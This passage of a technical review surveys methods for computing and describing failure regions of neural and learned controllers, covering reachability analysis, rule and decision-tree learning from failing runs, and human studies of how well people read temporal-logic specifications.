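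Akinwande and colleagues tested it on three systems: an actuated cart known as TORA, a simple car, and an aircraft whose controller adjusts its orientation. For each system they trained small, medium and large networks to imitate an existing controller. They then worked five steps back from the unsafe set, which is half a second for the cart and the aircraft and one second for the car. Here is the share of the permitted states inside the outer box for the medium networks, with the computing time:

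| System | State variables | HyBReach-MILP (earlier tool) | New method, one round | New method, repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 0.004% in 1 s | 0.004% in 3 s | 0.001% in 5 s |
| Car | 4 | 23% in 4,981 s | 2.1% in 55 s | 0.6% in 125 s |
| Aircraft | 6 | 63% in 1,903 s | 4.3% in 91 s | 0.02% in 1,060 s |

The earlier tool's aircraft box rules out little more than a third of the states, so it would be of little use to an engineer. Part of the difference comes from the 900-second limit on each optimisation problem. HyBReach-MILP often reached this limit on the two harder systems, and Akinwande and colleagues then used the looser bounds it had found by then.

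Even the refined aircraft box is about 290,000 times as large as the unsafe box it leads to. Some of this growth may be real, because the states that lead to a small box can be widely spread, but the measurements don't show how much is looseness.

### Finding a box that certainly leads to the target

An inner box needs a different method. Akinwande and colleagues search inside the outer box for a smaller one, then compute an over-approximation of where its states go next. If that lies wholly inside the target, every state in the smaller box certainly reaches it. They propose three ways to choose the box:

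- SHARP shrinks the outer box around its centre until the check succeeds.
- CRISP samples states from the outer box, keeps those that reach the target, and fits a box inside the convex hull of these states.
- CLEAN fits a box that contains none of the sampled states that miss the target.

The choice matters even in two dimensions. For the one-second braking failures, the best box SHARP could find spans gaps from 6.5 to 13.5 and speeds from 10.75 to 14.25. It covers 29 per cent of the failure region, because the centre of the outer box is close to the slanting edge. CRISP can move the box away from the centre, so it could find "speed above 10 and gap below 12", which covers 71 per cent.

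The published version of CRISP might not choose that box, however. It maximises the sum of the box's widths, which is easier to compute than the volume. This would favour "speed above 14", which has a total width of 1 + 20 = 21, compared with 5 + 12 = 17 for that box, but covers only 24 per cent of the failures.

CRISP produced the largest checked box for eight of the nine controllers, and CLEAN did so for the large car network. The boxes were still small. CRISP's had 0.9 to 3.4 per cent of the target's volume for the car and about 0.07 per cent for the aircraft. Each aircraft box took CRISP about an hour and a half. An earlier tool, BURNS, found larger boxes for the cart but didn't check them in this way, and found no box with any volume for the car or the aircraft.

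These inner boxes show where the controller certainly succeeds, not where it fails, because the target was the set of goal states. The same algorithm could take the unsafe set as its target and return boxes where the controller certainly fails, but the measurements don't show how large those boxes would be.

The full strategy, FaBRIC, combines forward and backward analysis to prove that a system is safe from a given set of starting states. For the car, it works forwards for 47 steps and backwards for 3. If none of the forward sets overlap the unsafe set and the last one doesn't overlap any of the backward sets, the car can't fail. Proving this took 260 to 409 seconds, compared with 1,158 to 2,928 seconds for forward analysis alone. The aircraft proof was about 1.7 times as fast, but the cart proof took roughly three times as long because the backward analysis took more time than it saved.

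A single box is the most convenient output in this section for a reader. The car's box needs only eight numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each of four variables. But Akinwande and colleagues report volumes instead of these limits, so their results don't show which positions, angles or speeds are dangerous.

### Growing regions around simulated runs

One box is a poor fit for a failure region with a complicated shape. Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani, in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers* (2019), build the safe and unsafe regions from many small polytopes. Their method requires the physics to be affine in each of a finite number of pieces, as in the braking example, and to have no random disturbances.

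The algorithm picks an unclassified state and simulates the run from there until it reaches the goal, leaves the permitted states, or enters a polytope with a known outcome. At each step it records the activation pattern and the piece of the physics that applies. It then widens the run into a sequence of polytopes. To do this, it uses a linear program to look for a large polytope around the starting state whose points all follow the same patterns and end in the same known region.

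In the braking example, a run starting at d = 15 and v = 9.5 has neuron 2 on during the first second and both neurons on during the next. The algorithm would fit a parallelogram around this starting state, inside the third piece of the table above. It adds such polytopes to the unsafe region, so later runs can stop as soon as they enter one. The region therefore grows backwards from known failures, although each simulation runs forwards.

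Every polytope has a proof, and the user can stop the algorithm at any time. Under mild assumptions about the sampling and the size of the polytopes, it eventually classifies every interior state that reaches the goal or leaves the permitted set.

From some starting states, the controller neither reaches its goal nor violates the safety limits. Sadraddini and colleagues found such states for an inverted pendulum next to a springy wall, where the controller had to bring the pendulum upright. Their networks had only about two ReLU neurons per layer and performed poorly. For some networks, an area of the map of starting states stayed unclassified. Runs from that area showed the pendulum repeatedly hitting the wall and bouncing off. It stayed within the limits on angle and speed, so checking only a safety property would miss this failure.

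Another map showed a thin unsafe strip, at angles between 0.05 and 0.10, inside a large safe area. There, a tiny change in the starting state determines whether the pendulum falls. Random testing could easily miss the strip, and a rule with rounded thresholds would probably misclassify part of it.

A person can read these maps because the pendulum has only two state variables, its angle and angular speed. With four or more variables, the output would be a list of polytopes that no single plot could show. The list would also be longer for larger networks, since each polytope must stay within one linear region at every step. Sadraddini and colleagues wanted to analyse the larger network behind their decision-tree controllers, but it was too big for the algorithm.

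### Recording when a run is unsafe

A description of a failure region can also distinguish the ways runs fail. For example, one run may cross a limit briefly, while another crosses it, recovers and crosses it again. *Behavioral Validation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Goyal, 2022) computes every such pattern for linear systems, which don't include neural controllers.

Goyal's main example is an oscillating particle with three state variables, x, y and z, which is unsafe when y is at least 0.4. From the permitted starting states, the particle can be unsafe at five time steps: 3, 4, 5, 12 and 13. Goyal records each run as five digits, one for each of these steps, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The code 11111 means the particle is unsafe at all five steps, and 01000 means it is unsafe only at step 4.

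Because the system is linear, the position at each step is a fixed weighted sum of the starting values. Being unsafe at step 3, for example, requires approximately

0.86x − 0.53y ≥ 0.4

at the start. Each digit therefore stands for one linear inequality or its negation, and the whole code is a predicate on the starting state. The variable z has no effect on y, so a reader can ignore it.

Five binary digits allow 32 codes, but only nine can occur. Goyal avoids testing all 32 by building a binary decision diagram, a graph that branches on one step at a time. The algorithm drops a branch as soon as no starting state satisfies its conditions, and it merges branches that have the same possible continuations. Merging reduces the diagram for the particle from 19 nodes to 13.

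The engineer can use the diagram to answer questions they didn't have in mind when building it, such as whether a run that is unsafe early on can be unsafe again later. Describing the failure region as a single set would lose this information.

Goyal tested the method on 20 systems with 2 to 30 variables and no varying disturbance. Each system had between 9 and 66 possible codes, and its merged diagram had between 13 and 265 nodes. Reordering the steps in a diagram changed its size by up to 52 per cent. A person can follow the particle's diagram, but not one with 200 nodes.

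Rounding errors can also make the merged diagrams wrong. When Goyal added a small disturbance to the particle, the full diagram had 12 codes but the merged one had 14, because the solver had joined branches that should have stayed separate. The complete characterisation is therefore exact in theory, but the computed version can include failures that don't occur or miss real ones.

With a ReLU controller, the later state is a different affine function of the starting state on each path. A diagram would have to track the activation patterns as well as the unsafe steps, so there would again be too many paths. For neural controllers, *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) uses guided simulation instead. It trains a second network to estimate how to change the starting state so that the run passes closer to a chosen unsafe point. The search typically needs far fewer simulations than S-TaLiRo,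 a widely used testing tool, but it returns individual failing runs and doesn't describe the states around them.

### Reasoning over a chosen set of predicates

The methods so far compute a set that the reader must then interpret. Policy predicate abstraction instead starts with readable conditions and does all its analysis in terms of them. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies it to ReLU networks that choose among a fixed set of actions, in systems whose variables are bounded integers.

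Each predicate is a linear condition, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y. The algorithm groups states that satisfy the same predicates. It then uses a solver to check whether the network's action takes any state in one group to a state in another. If no chain of such steps connects the starting states to the unsafe ones, the controller is safe.

A chain may still be false, because each step can use a different state from the same group. Suppose the gap d and speed v in the braking example are whole numbers, the car starts at d = 8 and v = 10, and the only predicate is "speed above 10". The starting state is then in the same group as d = 15, v = 10, where the network speeds the car up to v = 12, so the algorithm finds a chain from the starting state to a speed above 10. This chain is false because at d = 8 the network brakes to v = 8.

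To remove it, the algorithm adds a predicate that separates the two states, such as "gap at least 15". It repeats this until it proves the controller safe or finds a real failing run. Whole-number states can be split in only finitely many ways, so the process must end, though it may take many rounds.

An earlier version of the method added a predicate for every variable in which the two states differed. Vinzent and colleagues try to select only the variables that affect the network's choice of action. A solver starts from the state that allowed the false step and checks whether some variables can move towards their values in the other state without changing the action. The algorithm then adds predicates only for the remaining variables. This sometimes made verification faster, but no configuration was best overall.

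The individual predicates are easy to read, particularly when each involves one variable. The groups are harder to read because n predicates can produce up to 2ⁿ of them. The method also doesn't output a failure region directly. An engineer could over-approximate the region with the same predicates by collecting all groups from which a chain leads to failure. But many of the predicates, such as "gap at least 15", would reflect the false chains that the algorithm happened to find.

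### Failure maps for controllers that use cameras

All these methods except NExG, which needs only simulated runs, require formulas for the whole system. When a controller uses a camera, no formula gives the image for each position of the vehicle. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) uses a simulator to produce the images instead, and computes the failure region on a grid of vehicle states.

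The method was tested on an indoor navigation robot with five state variables and on TaxiNet, the runway-following system from the section on activation patterns. The TaxiNet aircraft travels at 5 metres per second. Its state consists of its distance from the centre line, position along the runway and heading. A run fails if the aircraft gets 10 metres or more from the centre line, which takes it off the runway.

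Chakraborty and Bansal divided the range of each variable into 101 values, giving about 1.03 million states. For each state, a flight simulator produced the camera image, the network estimated the aircraft's position and heading, and the steering rule turned these estimates into an action. The calculation then needed only the table of these actions.

The next step uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which assigns each state a value, the smallest safety margin reached during the run from that state. On the runway, the margin is 10 metres minus the distance from the centre line. If the aircraft starts 4 metres from the line and at some point drifts to 7, the starting state's value is at most 3 metres. A value of zero or less means the aircraft leaves the runway. The algorithm computes these values backwards in time by solving a differential equation on the grid.

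An aircraft that starts near the runway's edge and points outwards may leave the runway even with perfect estimates, so the camera network doesn't cause every failure. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore repeated the calculation with the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Subtracting this smaller failure region from the original leaves the starting states from which the network's errors cause failure.

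These extra failures were concentrated near the left and right edges of the runway, and their extent varied with the aircraft's position along it. The network's errors were also unusually large when the aircraft was near an edge and facing away from the centre line. Images from these states show only a small part of the runway, so they give the network little information. A person still has to look at the images to find this explanation, but can use the grid to choose which ones to examine.

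The closed-loop calculation also separates harmful errors near the edge of the runway from errors in the middle that leave the aircraft enough room to recover.

The results are less certain than a proof because the method could miss a narrow failure region between grid points, which are 22 centimetres, 1.5 metres and about half a degree apart. Each map also applies only to the simulated conditions, such as one runway at one time of day. Finer grids and more variables quickly increase the computation required. With the same 101 values per variable, a system with five variables would require about ten billion states.

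The computer's output is a table of a million values, too many to read directly. Plots of two variables at a time show where the failures are, and a person can summarise them as "near the edge and facing away from the centre line". This phrase is readable but has no thresholds, so an engineer can't measure its coverage or purity or use it in a runtime guard. A program that learns rules from labelled examples could get thresholds directly from the grid, since every point has three named variables and a label marking whether the run fails.

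## Rules and decision trees learned from failing runs

A learning program can easily find thresholds that separate a given set of failing runs from passing ones. It is harder to know whether those thresholds hold for other runs. Many methods therefore test each rule by repeating a loop:

1. Run the system and label each run as failing or passing.
2. Learn a small rule that separates the two groups.
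3. Generate new runs that could refute the rule.
4. Add them to the data and return to step 2.

The loop needs only the inputs and the outcome of each run, so it works for any type of controller, including one that uses a camera.

### Learning a rule by trying to refute it

*When Does My Program Do This?* (Kampmann, Havrikov and colleagues, 2020) applies this loop to ordinary software. Its tool, Alhazen, learns decision trees over features of a program's input, such as the words it contains, its length and the size of its numbers.

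Alhazen's introductory example is a calculator that handles sqrt(4) but hangs on sqrt(-900). From these two runs, Alhazen learns a tentative rule that the calculator fails when the number is at most −445.5. It then tests cos(-446.5), which should fail under this rule, and cos(-444.5), which should pass. Both pass, so it moves the threshold to −673.25. After 29 rounds, its rule is "the function is sqrt and the number is at most 0".

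Alhazen chooses new inputs by taking each path through the tree and negating every possible subset of its conditions. For the final rule, this means trying sqrt and the other functions, each with numbers above and below the threshold. Alhazen then uses a grammar that defines the permitted inputs to generate an example of each combination.

The grammar doesn't allow numbers between −1 and 1, so any threshold in that range would fit the tests as well as the one in the final rule. The rule predicts that sqrt(0) hangs, which would be surprising, but further rounds couldn't check this.

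The same loop works on the braking example. Here are three rounds for crashes in the first second:

| Round | New runs | Outcome | Rule for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d = 5, v = 7 | Passes | Speed above 9.5 |
| | d = 5, v = 12 | Fails | |
| 2 | d = 5, v = 9.8 | Passes | Speed above 11.5 |
| | d = 18, v = 11 | Passes | |
| 3 | d = 5, v = 11 | Fails | Speed above 10.4 and gap below 11.5 |

After five runs, the rule covers 63 per cent of the failure region without any false alarms. More rounds would improve the thresholds, but the tree would need ever more steps to follow the slanting edge. If the engineer added 2v − d as a feature, two conditions would be enough for an exact rule. A rule that used only the gap could not have a purity above 33 per cent.

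### How well Alhazen's rules predict failures

Some real bugs can be described by very simple rules. Alhazen traced a memory error in NetHack, a game with about 240,000 lines of code, to configuration file lines longer than 619 characters.

The main evaluation covered 25 bugs, most of them in the command-line tools grep and find and in programs that process JavaScript. The rules correctly predicted the outcome for 92 per cent of new inputs, and 95 per cent of the inputs they marked as failing did fail. When Kampmann and colleagues used the rules to generate inputs that should fail, 68.5 per cent did. These rules are fitted and then tested, and they lack the purity guarantee that the sampling methods give for boxes.

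The test sets contained equal numbers of failing and passing inputs, which makes the rules look more precise than they would be for a rare failure. A single rule with these average scores would catch about 89 per cent of failures and raise a false alarm on about 5 per cent of passing inputs. If only 1 per cent of inputs failed, its purity would drop to about 16 per cent, meaning that most of its alarms would be false.

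Rare failures also give the learner few examples. One grep bug affects characters whose lower-case form takes fewer bytes than the upper-case form. Kampmann and colleagues could generate only 25 failing inputs and trained on six of them. Alhazen had no feature for the number of bytes, so its tree tests for one such character, a capital I with a dot. The tree also contains two conditions on length that fit the examples by coincidence. A programmer might still guess the cause from the tree, because it points to an unusual Unicode character.

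Alhazen's predictions were worst, at 66 per cent, for a bug that occurs when a search pattern matches the text. Its features describe the pattern and the text separately, so they couldn't express this condition. Kampmann and colleagues recommend adapting the features to each program, but they kept the general ones for their evaluation because features chosen with the answer in mind would make any tool look good.

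### Rules about events during a run

A rule about the starting state can't describe a later event, such as another car signalling halfway through the run. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, can describe such events. Its formulas compare a quantity with a number, combine comparisons using "and", "or" and "not", and specify when they must hold. The symbol □[0,1] means "at every moment from 0 to 1 seconds", and ◇[0,1] means "at some moment from 0 to 1 seconds".

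Take the car from the previous section that starts at d = 15 and v = 9.5 and hits the wall between one and two seconds later:

| Time in seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 15 | 4 | −1 |
| Speed | 9.5 | 11 | 5 |

The formula ◇[0,1](v > 10) is true for this run because the speed is 11 at one second. The formula □[0,1](v > 10) is false because the speed starts at 9.5. The controller acts once a second, so only the speeds at 0 and 1 seconds count.

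In the braking example, the formula ◇[0,1](v > 10) happens to hold in exactly the runs that crash. It is shorter than the predicate on starting states, "v > 10, or v > 9 and d + v > 20", but nobody can check it before the car sets off.

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, search for formulas that describe the disturbances that cause a simulated car to crash. These disturbances are the behaviour of other road users and errors in the car's sensors. The car follows hand-written driving rules, but the search treats it as a black box and could also be used on a neural controller.

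The search imitates evolution, starting with 1,000 random formulas and running for 30 generations. In each generation, it keeps some of the better formulas, combines parts of others and replaces some parts at random. To score a formula, it simulates several runs that satisfy it. A run without a crash scores zero, and a crash scores higher if its disturbances are more probable. The winning formula should therefore describe runs that often crash under probable disturbances.

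Purely random disturbances would rarely satisfy a strict formula, so the program converts each formula into constraints. If the formula is "the other car signals or brakes hard", the program picks one of the two at random, requires it, and draws everything else from the usual probabilities.

### What the formulas revealed about the car

In one scenario, the car wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. Every 0.18 seconds, the oncoming car has a 2.4 per cent chance of doing something unusual, such as changing its speed or switching its turn signal. The search found these formulas for three starting positions:

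| Oncoming car | Formula in words | Runs that crash |
|---|---|---|
| 29 m away at 10 m/s | It accelerates hard for the first 0.36 seconds | 96.8% |
| 29 m away at 20 m/s | It signals a turn at the start but drives straight on | 99.4% |
| 43 m away at 29 m/s | It signals or brakes hard during the first 0.36 seconds | 16.4% |

These suggest that the tested car doesn't allow for a sudden increase in the other car's speed and relies too readily on its turn signal. The false signal matters more under the assumed probabilities, because it has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring at the first step, while the chance of two hard accelerations in a row is one in a million.

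The last formula describes failures poorly, since five out of six runs that satisfy it end safely. It still produced about 90 times as many crashes as the comparison method, importance sampling, which makes rare disturbances more common so that fewer runs are needed to find failures. Importance sampling here gave all seven options, including "nothing unusual", the same probability, so most of its runs were full of unusual events unrelated to the crash. The comparison favours the formulas, because the search had evaluated up to 30,000 of them before Corso and Kochenderfer counted the crashes.

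In the other scenario, the car approaches a crosswalk at 11.7 metres per second while a pedestrian starts to cross. Corso and Kochenderfer tested two levels of sensor noise. With the best formulas, every run ended in a crash at both levels, compared with 13 per cent of runs at one level and 8 per cent at the other with importance sampling.

One of these formulas requires the pedestrian to accelerate by exactly 0.019 metres per second squared in one direction and −0.026 in the other, at every moment. This fixes the pedestrian's entire path, so only the sensor noise can vary. Like Prophecy's boxes with no width, the formula covers almost none of the failure region. But all 500 independent runs ended in a crash, so its purity is at least 99.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

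A formula scores higher if the crashes it describes are more probable, but not if it covers more kinds of crash. Corso and Kochenderfer leave better coverage to future work. They also consider these formulas easy to understand, but only tests with people can show whether they are.

### Searching for worse failures after each correction

Random new runs may never reach a rare failure, so *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) searches for the conditions in which a controller does worst. Its tool, REGUARD, analyses three learned controllers for computer networks. Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, Sage sets the rate at which a computer sends data, and Park assigns jobs to servers.

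A failure here is an avoidable loss of performance, not a violated safety property. REGUARD runs the controller and several established methods under the same network conditions, and measures how far the controller falls short of the best one. The procedure works as follows:

1. A search program, itself trained by trial and error, looks for conditions that cause a large loss.
2. REGUARD compares the controller's decisions with those of the best reference method. It marks risky states and labels them "back off" or "push harder", or "abstain" if the right correction is unclear.
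3. A rule learner finds combinations of thresholds that predict these labels.
4. The search starts again, now against the controller with the rules in place. REGUARD learns a new set of rules from all the examples collected so far.

Learning the rules afresh each time lets REGUARD loosen or tighten earlier thresholds, and avoids a growing pile of exceptions.

Each threshold is a percentile of the values seen in normal operation. One rule for Pensieve applies when the playback buffer and a recent download speed are in their lowest tenth, a recent delay is in its highest twentieth, and the next piece of video is unusually large. It then keeps the bitrate below 750 kilobits per second. The rule is readable, but an engineer would have to look up the percentiles to know what "lowest tenth" means in seconds of buffer.

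The table shows the average loss that the search could find after each round. The figures for Pensieve are on a logarithmic scale.

| Controller | Normal conditions | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 15.3% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 33.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Pensieve | 1.09 | 4.84 | 1.93 | 1.22 | 1.24 |

The paper is inconsistent about Park's starting loss, which it gives as 43.5 per cent elsewhere. The rules also slightly improved performance in normal conditions, while retraining the networks on difficult cases often made it worse.

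Under the conditions the search found, Park sent 76.3 per cent of jobs to one slow server, compared with 5.6 per cent normally, even though a fast server was idle at 98 per cent of the decisions. A person can summarise this fault as "Park overloads a slow server while fast ones are free". The learned rule is less direct, requiring a small job, extra load on server 1, little load on server 9 and an uneven load overall, each relative to a percentile.

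Hè and colleagues prove that the loss found by their search is close to the worst possible if the search is nearly optimal and the reference methods are nearly as good as the best available. The theorem doesn't cover the rules, which are fitted and then tested on new network conditions by measuring the controller's performance. These tests don't measure how many risky states a rule covers or how often it applies needlessly.

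The labels may also be imprecise. Hè and colleagues describe a state as risky if the loss over the whole run is large and the reference method does better from that state onwards. But their formula uses only the first condition, so it would mark every state in a bad run as risky. If all the reference methods do badly, the loss looks small and the failure goes unlabelled, even if a better method could have avoided it.

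### Learning from nearby runs that pass

An engineer with one failing test may want to know what would have prevented the failure. A counterfactual is a version of the test changed so that it passes. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) describes DeCaF, a tool that generates counterfactuals and summarises them in a rule. DeCaF works on models built in Simulink, a widely used program for simulating physical systems.

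DeCaF first searches for failing tests and trains a model to predict whether a test will pass. It then uses this model to find up to seven changed versions of each failing test that it predicts will pass. The model only learns which inputs are associated with which outcomes, although the paper calls it causal, so DeCaF replays each changed test in the simulator to confirm that it passes. Finally, it fits a decision tree to the versions that pass and extracts a "success assertion".

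In the main example, a car's engine exceeds 4,750 revolutions per minute within the first 10 seconds. The assertion has three conditions:

- The throttle is at most 54.5 for the first 7 seconds.
- The brake is at least 212.3 from about 17 to 33 seconds.
- The throttle is at most 59.3 from about 36 to 42 seconds.

Only the condition on the first 7 seconds can help explain the failure. The other two concern events after the 10 seconds, so they can't affect whether the engine exceeds the limit in that time. They are irrelevant, like the warning light in the hand-written braking program, and could mislead an engineer looking for the cause.

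Ghazal and colleagues tested DeCaF on an automatic transmission, an adaptive cruise control and five cars following one another. The search found 402 failing tests, which violated 13 of the 15 requirements. DeCaF gives no information about the other two requirements, which may always hold or may fail too rarely for the search to find.

The results depend on how DeCaF looks for passing versions and which predictive model it uses:

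| Search and model | Tests repaired | Necessity | Sufficiency | Conditions per rule | New inputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest passing test, model tree | 82% | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.7 | 71% |
| Genetic search, random forest | 70% | 0.72 | 0.90 | 2.4 | 69% |
| Random changes, model tree | 55% | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.6 | 89% |

Necessity measures how often the failure returns when DeCaF undoes the changes to one input, such as the throttle. Sufficiency measures how often the test still passes when DeCaF keeps the changed values and randomizes the rest. Choosing the nearest passing test repairs the most failures but often changes more than it needs to. This method's sufficiency score comes only from the line of cars, because in the other two systems it changed every value, leaving none to randomize.

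The last column is the most relevant for judging the rules. Ghazal and colleagues created 50 new inputs for each rule, varying only the values that DeCaF had changed and keeping them within the rule's limits. With the two more effective searches, about 30 per cent of these inputs still failed. The paper describes the assertions as "guaranteeing correct behavior", but they are fitted to at most seven examples and do not guarantee it.

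Negating a success assertion also doesn't describe the failure region. Suppose the failing state in the braking example is d = 5, v = 12, and DeCaF changes only the gap. At that speed, the car is safe for the next second if the gap is at least 16, so "the gap is at least 16" would be a correct success assertion. Its negation, "the gap is below 16", includes every slow car near the wall, and most of those are safe.

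### Computing the labels from a model

In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) calculate labels for all states instead of collecting failing runs. They want to explain a shield, a runtime guard that lists the permitted actions in each state. Such a list can have thousands of entries, so they aim to replace it with small decision trees.

They start with a model that has a finite number of states and gives the probability of each next state after every action. An algorithm calculates the risk of an action, which is the probability of a violation within a chosen number of steps if the system takes that action and then always the safest one available. The user sets a limit on this risk, and each state falls into one of four categories:

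- Safe: all actions are within the limit.
- Critical: some actions are within the limit and others are not.
- Dangerous: no action is within the limit.
- Unsafe: the violation has already occurred.

One decision tree sorts the states into categories. A second tree shows which actions the shield allows in the current category. If the user asks why the shield blocks an action, a third tree shows what could happen next.

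In the paper's example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second tree allows only braking because the distance is less than 5 metres. The third shows that keeping the same speed would take the vehicle to position 5, where even braking would be too late. Rieder and colleagues report that their trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shields.

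The calculation includes every state in the model, so it doesn't miss rare failures as sampling can. A program can also check the tree against the label of every state. If the tree matches every label, it has the same guarantee as the labels, but only for the model.

The choice of features still affects the length of the description. The basic conditions compare one variable with a constant, so a tree whose only features are the two positions would need a separate step for almost every position of the vehicle. Adding the distance between the two positions as a feature removes this problem, and users can supply such conditions themselves.

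These trees describe what the system could do safely, not what the trained controller does. Suppose the car in the braking example can slow by up to 8 metres per second each second. At d = 5 and v = 12, the network slows it by only 5 and the car hits the wall. Slowing by 8 would leave a gap of 1 metre, and the car could stop in the next second. The state is therefore critical, with a risk of zero under the safest actions, even though the car crashes under the network's control. To describe the network's own mistakes, an engineer could mark the states where the shield blocks its chosen action and fit a tree to those.

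### Does the rule describe the controller or the tests?

A learned rule may reflect the choice of test runs more than the controller's behavior. For example, a loop that drew all its new runs from Bak and Tran's random simulations of ACAS Xu could have gone a very long time without rejecting the false rule that collisions occur only below 453 feet per second.

Kampmann and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since they used the same generator to refine the rules and to test whether the rules could produce failures. That generator tends to produce short inputs, so a rule might work only for those. They knew of no other suitable generator, and argue that the rules are useful even if they work only with this one. Their 92 per cent accuracy is better evidence because those test inputs came from a different generator, although it too tended to produce inputs similar to the original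 failure.

For REGUARD, a small remaining loss could mean that few failures are left or that the search can no longer find them. Hè and colleagues therefore tested the rules from the first round on conditions that other tools had generated. The rules removed 90 and 99 per cent of Sage's loss on conditions from two of these tools, and 75 per cent of Pensieve's on random conditions. On conditions from a tool called Indago, they removed only 22 per cent of Pensieve's loss and 36 per cent of Park's. The rules therefore also work on conditions other than those that produced them, but they clearly miss some of the controllers' weaknesses.

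A rule can also describe conditions under which any controller would fail. REGUARD reduces this risk by comparing each controller with other methods under the same conditions. Chakraborty and Bansal made a similar comparison when they repeated their runway calculation with the aircraft's true position. Corso and Kochenderfer make no such comparison. In one of their crosswalk crashes, the pedestrian walks into the car just as it passes, and the formula doesn't show whether a better driver could have avoided the crash.

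A rule cannot be more accurate than the simulator. Ghazal and colleagues treat the simulator's results as correct, so replaying the tests corrects errors in their predictive model but not in the simulation. Hè and colleagues ran Sage on a real Linux system with emulated network links, which makes such errors less likely. The driving formulas depend on assumed probabilities as well as simulated physics. If false turn signals were 100 times rarer than Corso and Kochenderfer assumed, their search might choose a different formula for the same car.

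## Whether people can understand and use the descriptions

An accurate rule is of little use if readers misinterpret it. Most researchers in this area judge readability by counting polytopes, conditions or tree nodes. Rieder and colleagues, for example, measure how explainable a tree is by counting its nodes. In one of their tests, a car on a three-lane road, the shield has 232,216 entries and a single tree for it has 555 nodes. Their layered version needs a first tree of 57 nodes and a second that averages 45. They did not test whether people understand the smaller trees better, leaving that to a future user study.

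Human studies are rare in research on explainable AI. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI for terms that suggest human involvement. They found such terms in 253 papers, but only 128 of these, 0.7 per cent of all the papers searched, included some kind of human study. The search could miss studies that use other terms, but it would have to miss a great many for human studies to be common.

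### Checking a robot's behaviour from a formula

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can use signal temporal logic, the language of timed conditions that Corso and Kochenderfer used for car crashes. Their 62 participants were mostly volunteers from the general public, and 13 counted as familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case had a starting map and a formula that limited how the blue team could move. The participant chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the formula wins, some plans that satisfy it lose, or no plan can satisfy it.

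The average score was 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Participants saw the formulas as raw symbols, indented English text or decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Formula size, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, had no significant effect either.

Most of the errors were in the dangerous direction. Participants were usually right when the formula guaranteed a win, but more often than not they were wrong when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. Someone could easily make the same mistake with the braking example, by testing the rule "safe if the gap is at least 5 metres" at a speed of 7, seeing the car stay clear of the wall, and approving the rule without trying a speed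 of 12.

People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people think harder about possible losses. Each of the 55 participants judged whether ten specifications were valid. Two groups had to draw three winning paths before calling a specification valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, a program checked whether each path obeyed the specification.

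| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the specification only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although drawing paths roughly doubled the time. These figures also leave out eight people who gave up.

Overall accuracy was 45 per cent in the first experiment and 65 per cent in the second, but the second offered only two answers, so guessing alone would give 50 per cent. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it in about 18 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 30 per cent in the second.

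Many of the errors occurred even though people read the formula correctly. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They just didn't find a path that showed the specification was invalid. One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show people such edge cases automatically. For a failure region, a tool could print a failing state and a nearby safe one beside each predicate.

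Checking a single case is probably easier than judging every case that a formula allows. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) studied how learners and researchers understand a related temporal logic. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the part of that study's data in which people decided whether a single run satisfied a formula, and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. But the *Little Tricky Logic* participants already knew the logic and had only two answers to choose from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

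### Finding the condition that triggers a fault

An experiment in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) comes closer to describing a controller's failures. The paper introduces ASQ-IT, a tool for searching recordings of a neural controller that drives a simulated car. Users choose conditions from menus, such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4", and the tool plays the matching clips.

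In the first test, 40 people recruited online tried to match these queries to clips and written descriptions. After about ten minutes of training, they answered four of the six questions with about 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring conditions on the middle of a clip. People can evidently recognise what a short combination of named conditions means, even if they have trouble working out everything a formula permits.

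In the second study, 13 graduate students looked for the cause of a planted fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then it began trying to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT. The other five watched videos that an algorithm had selected as important and could not search for particular situations.

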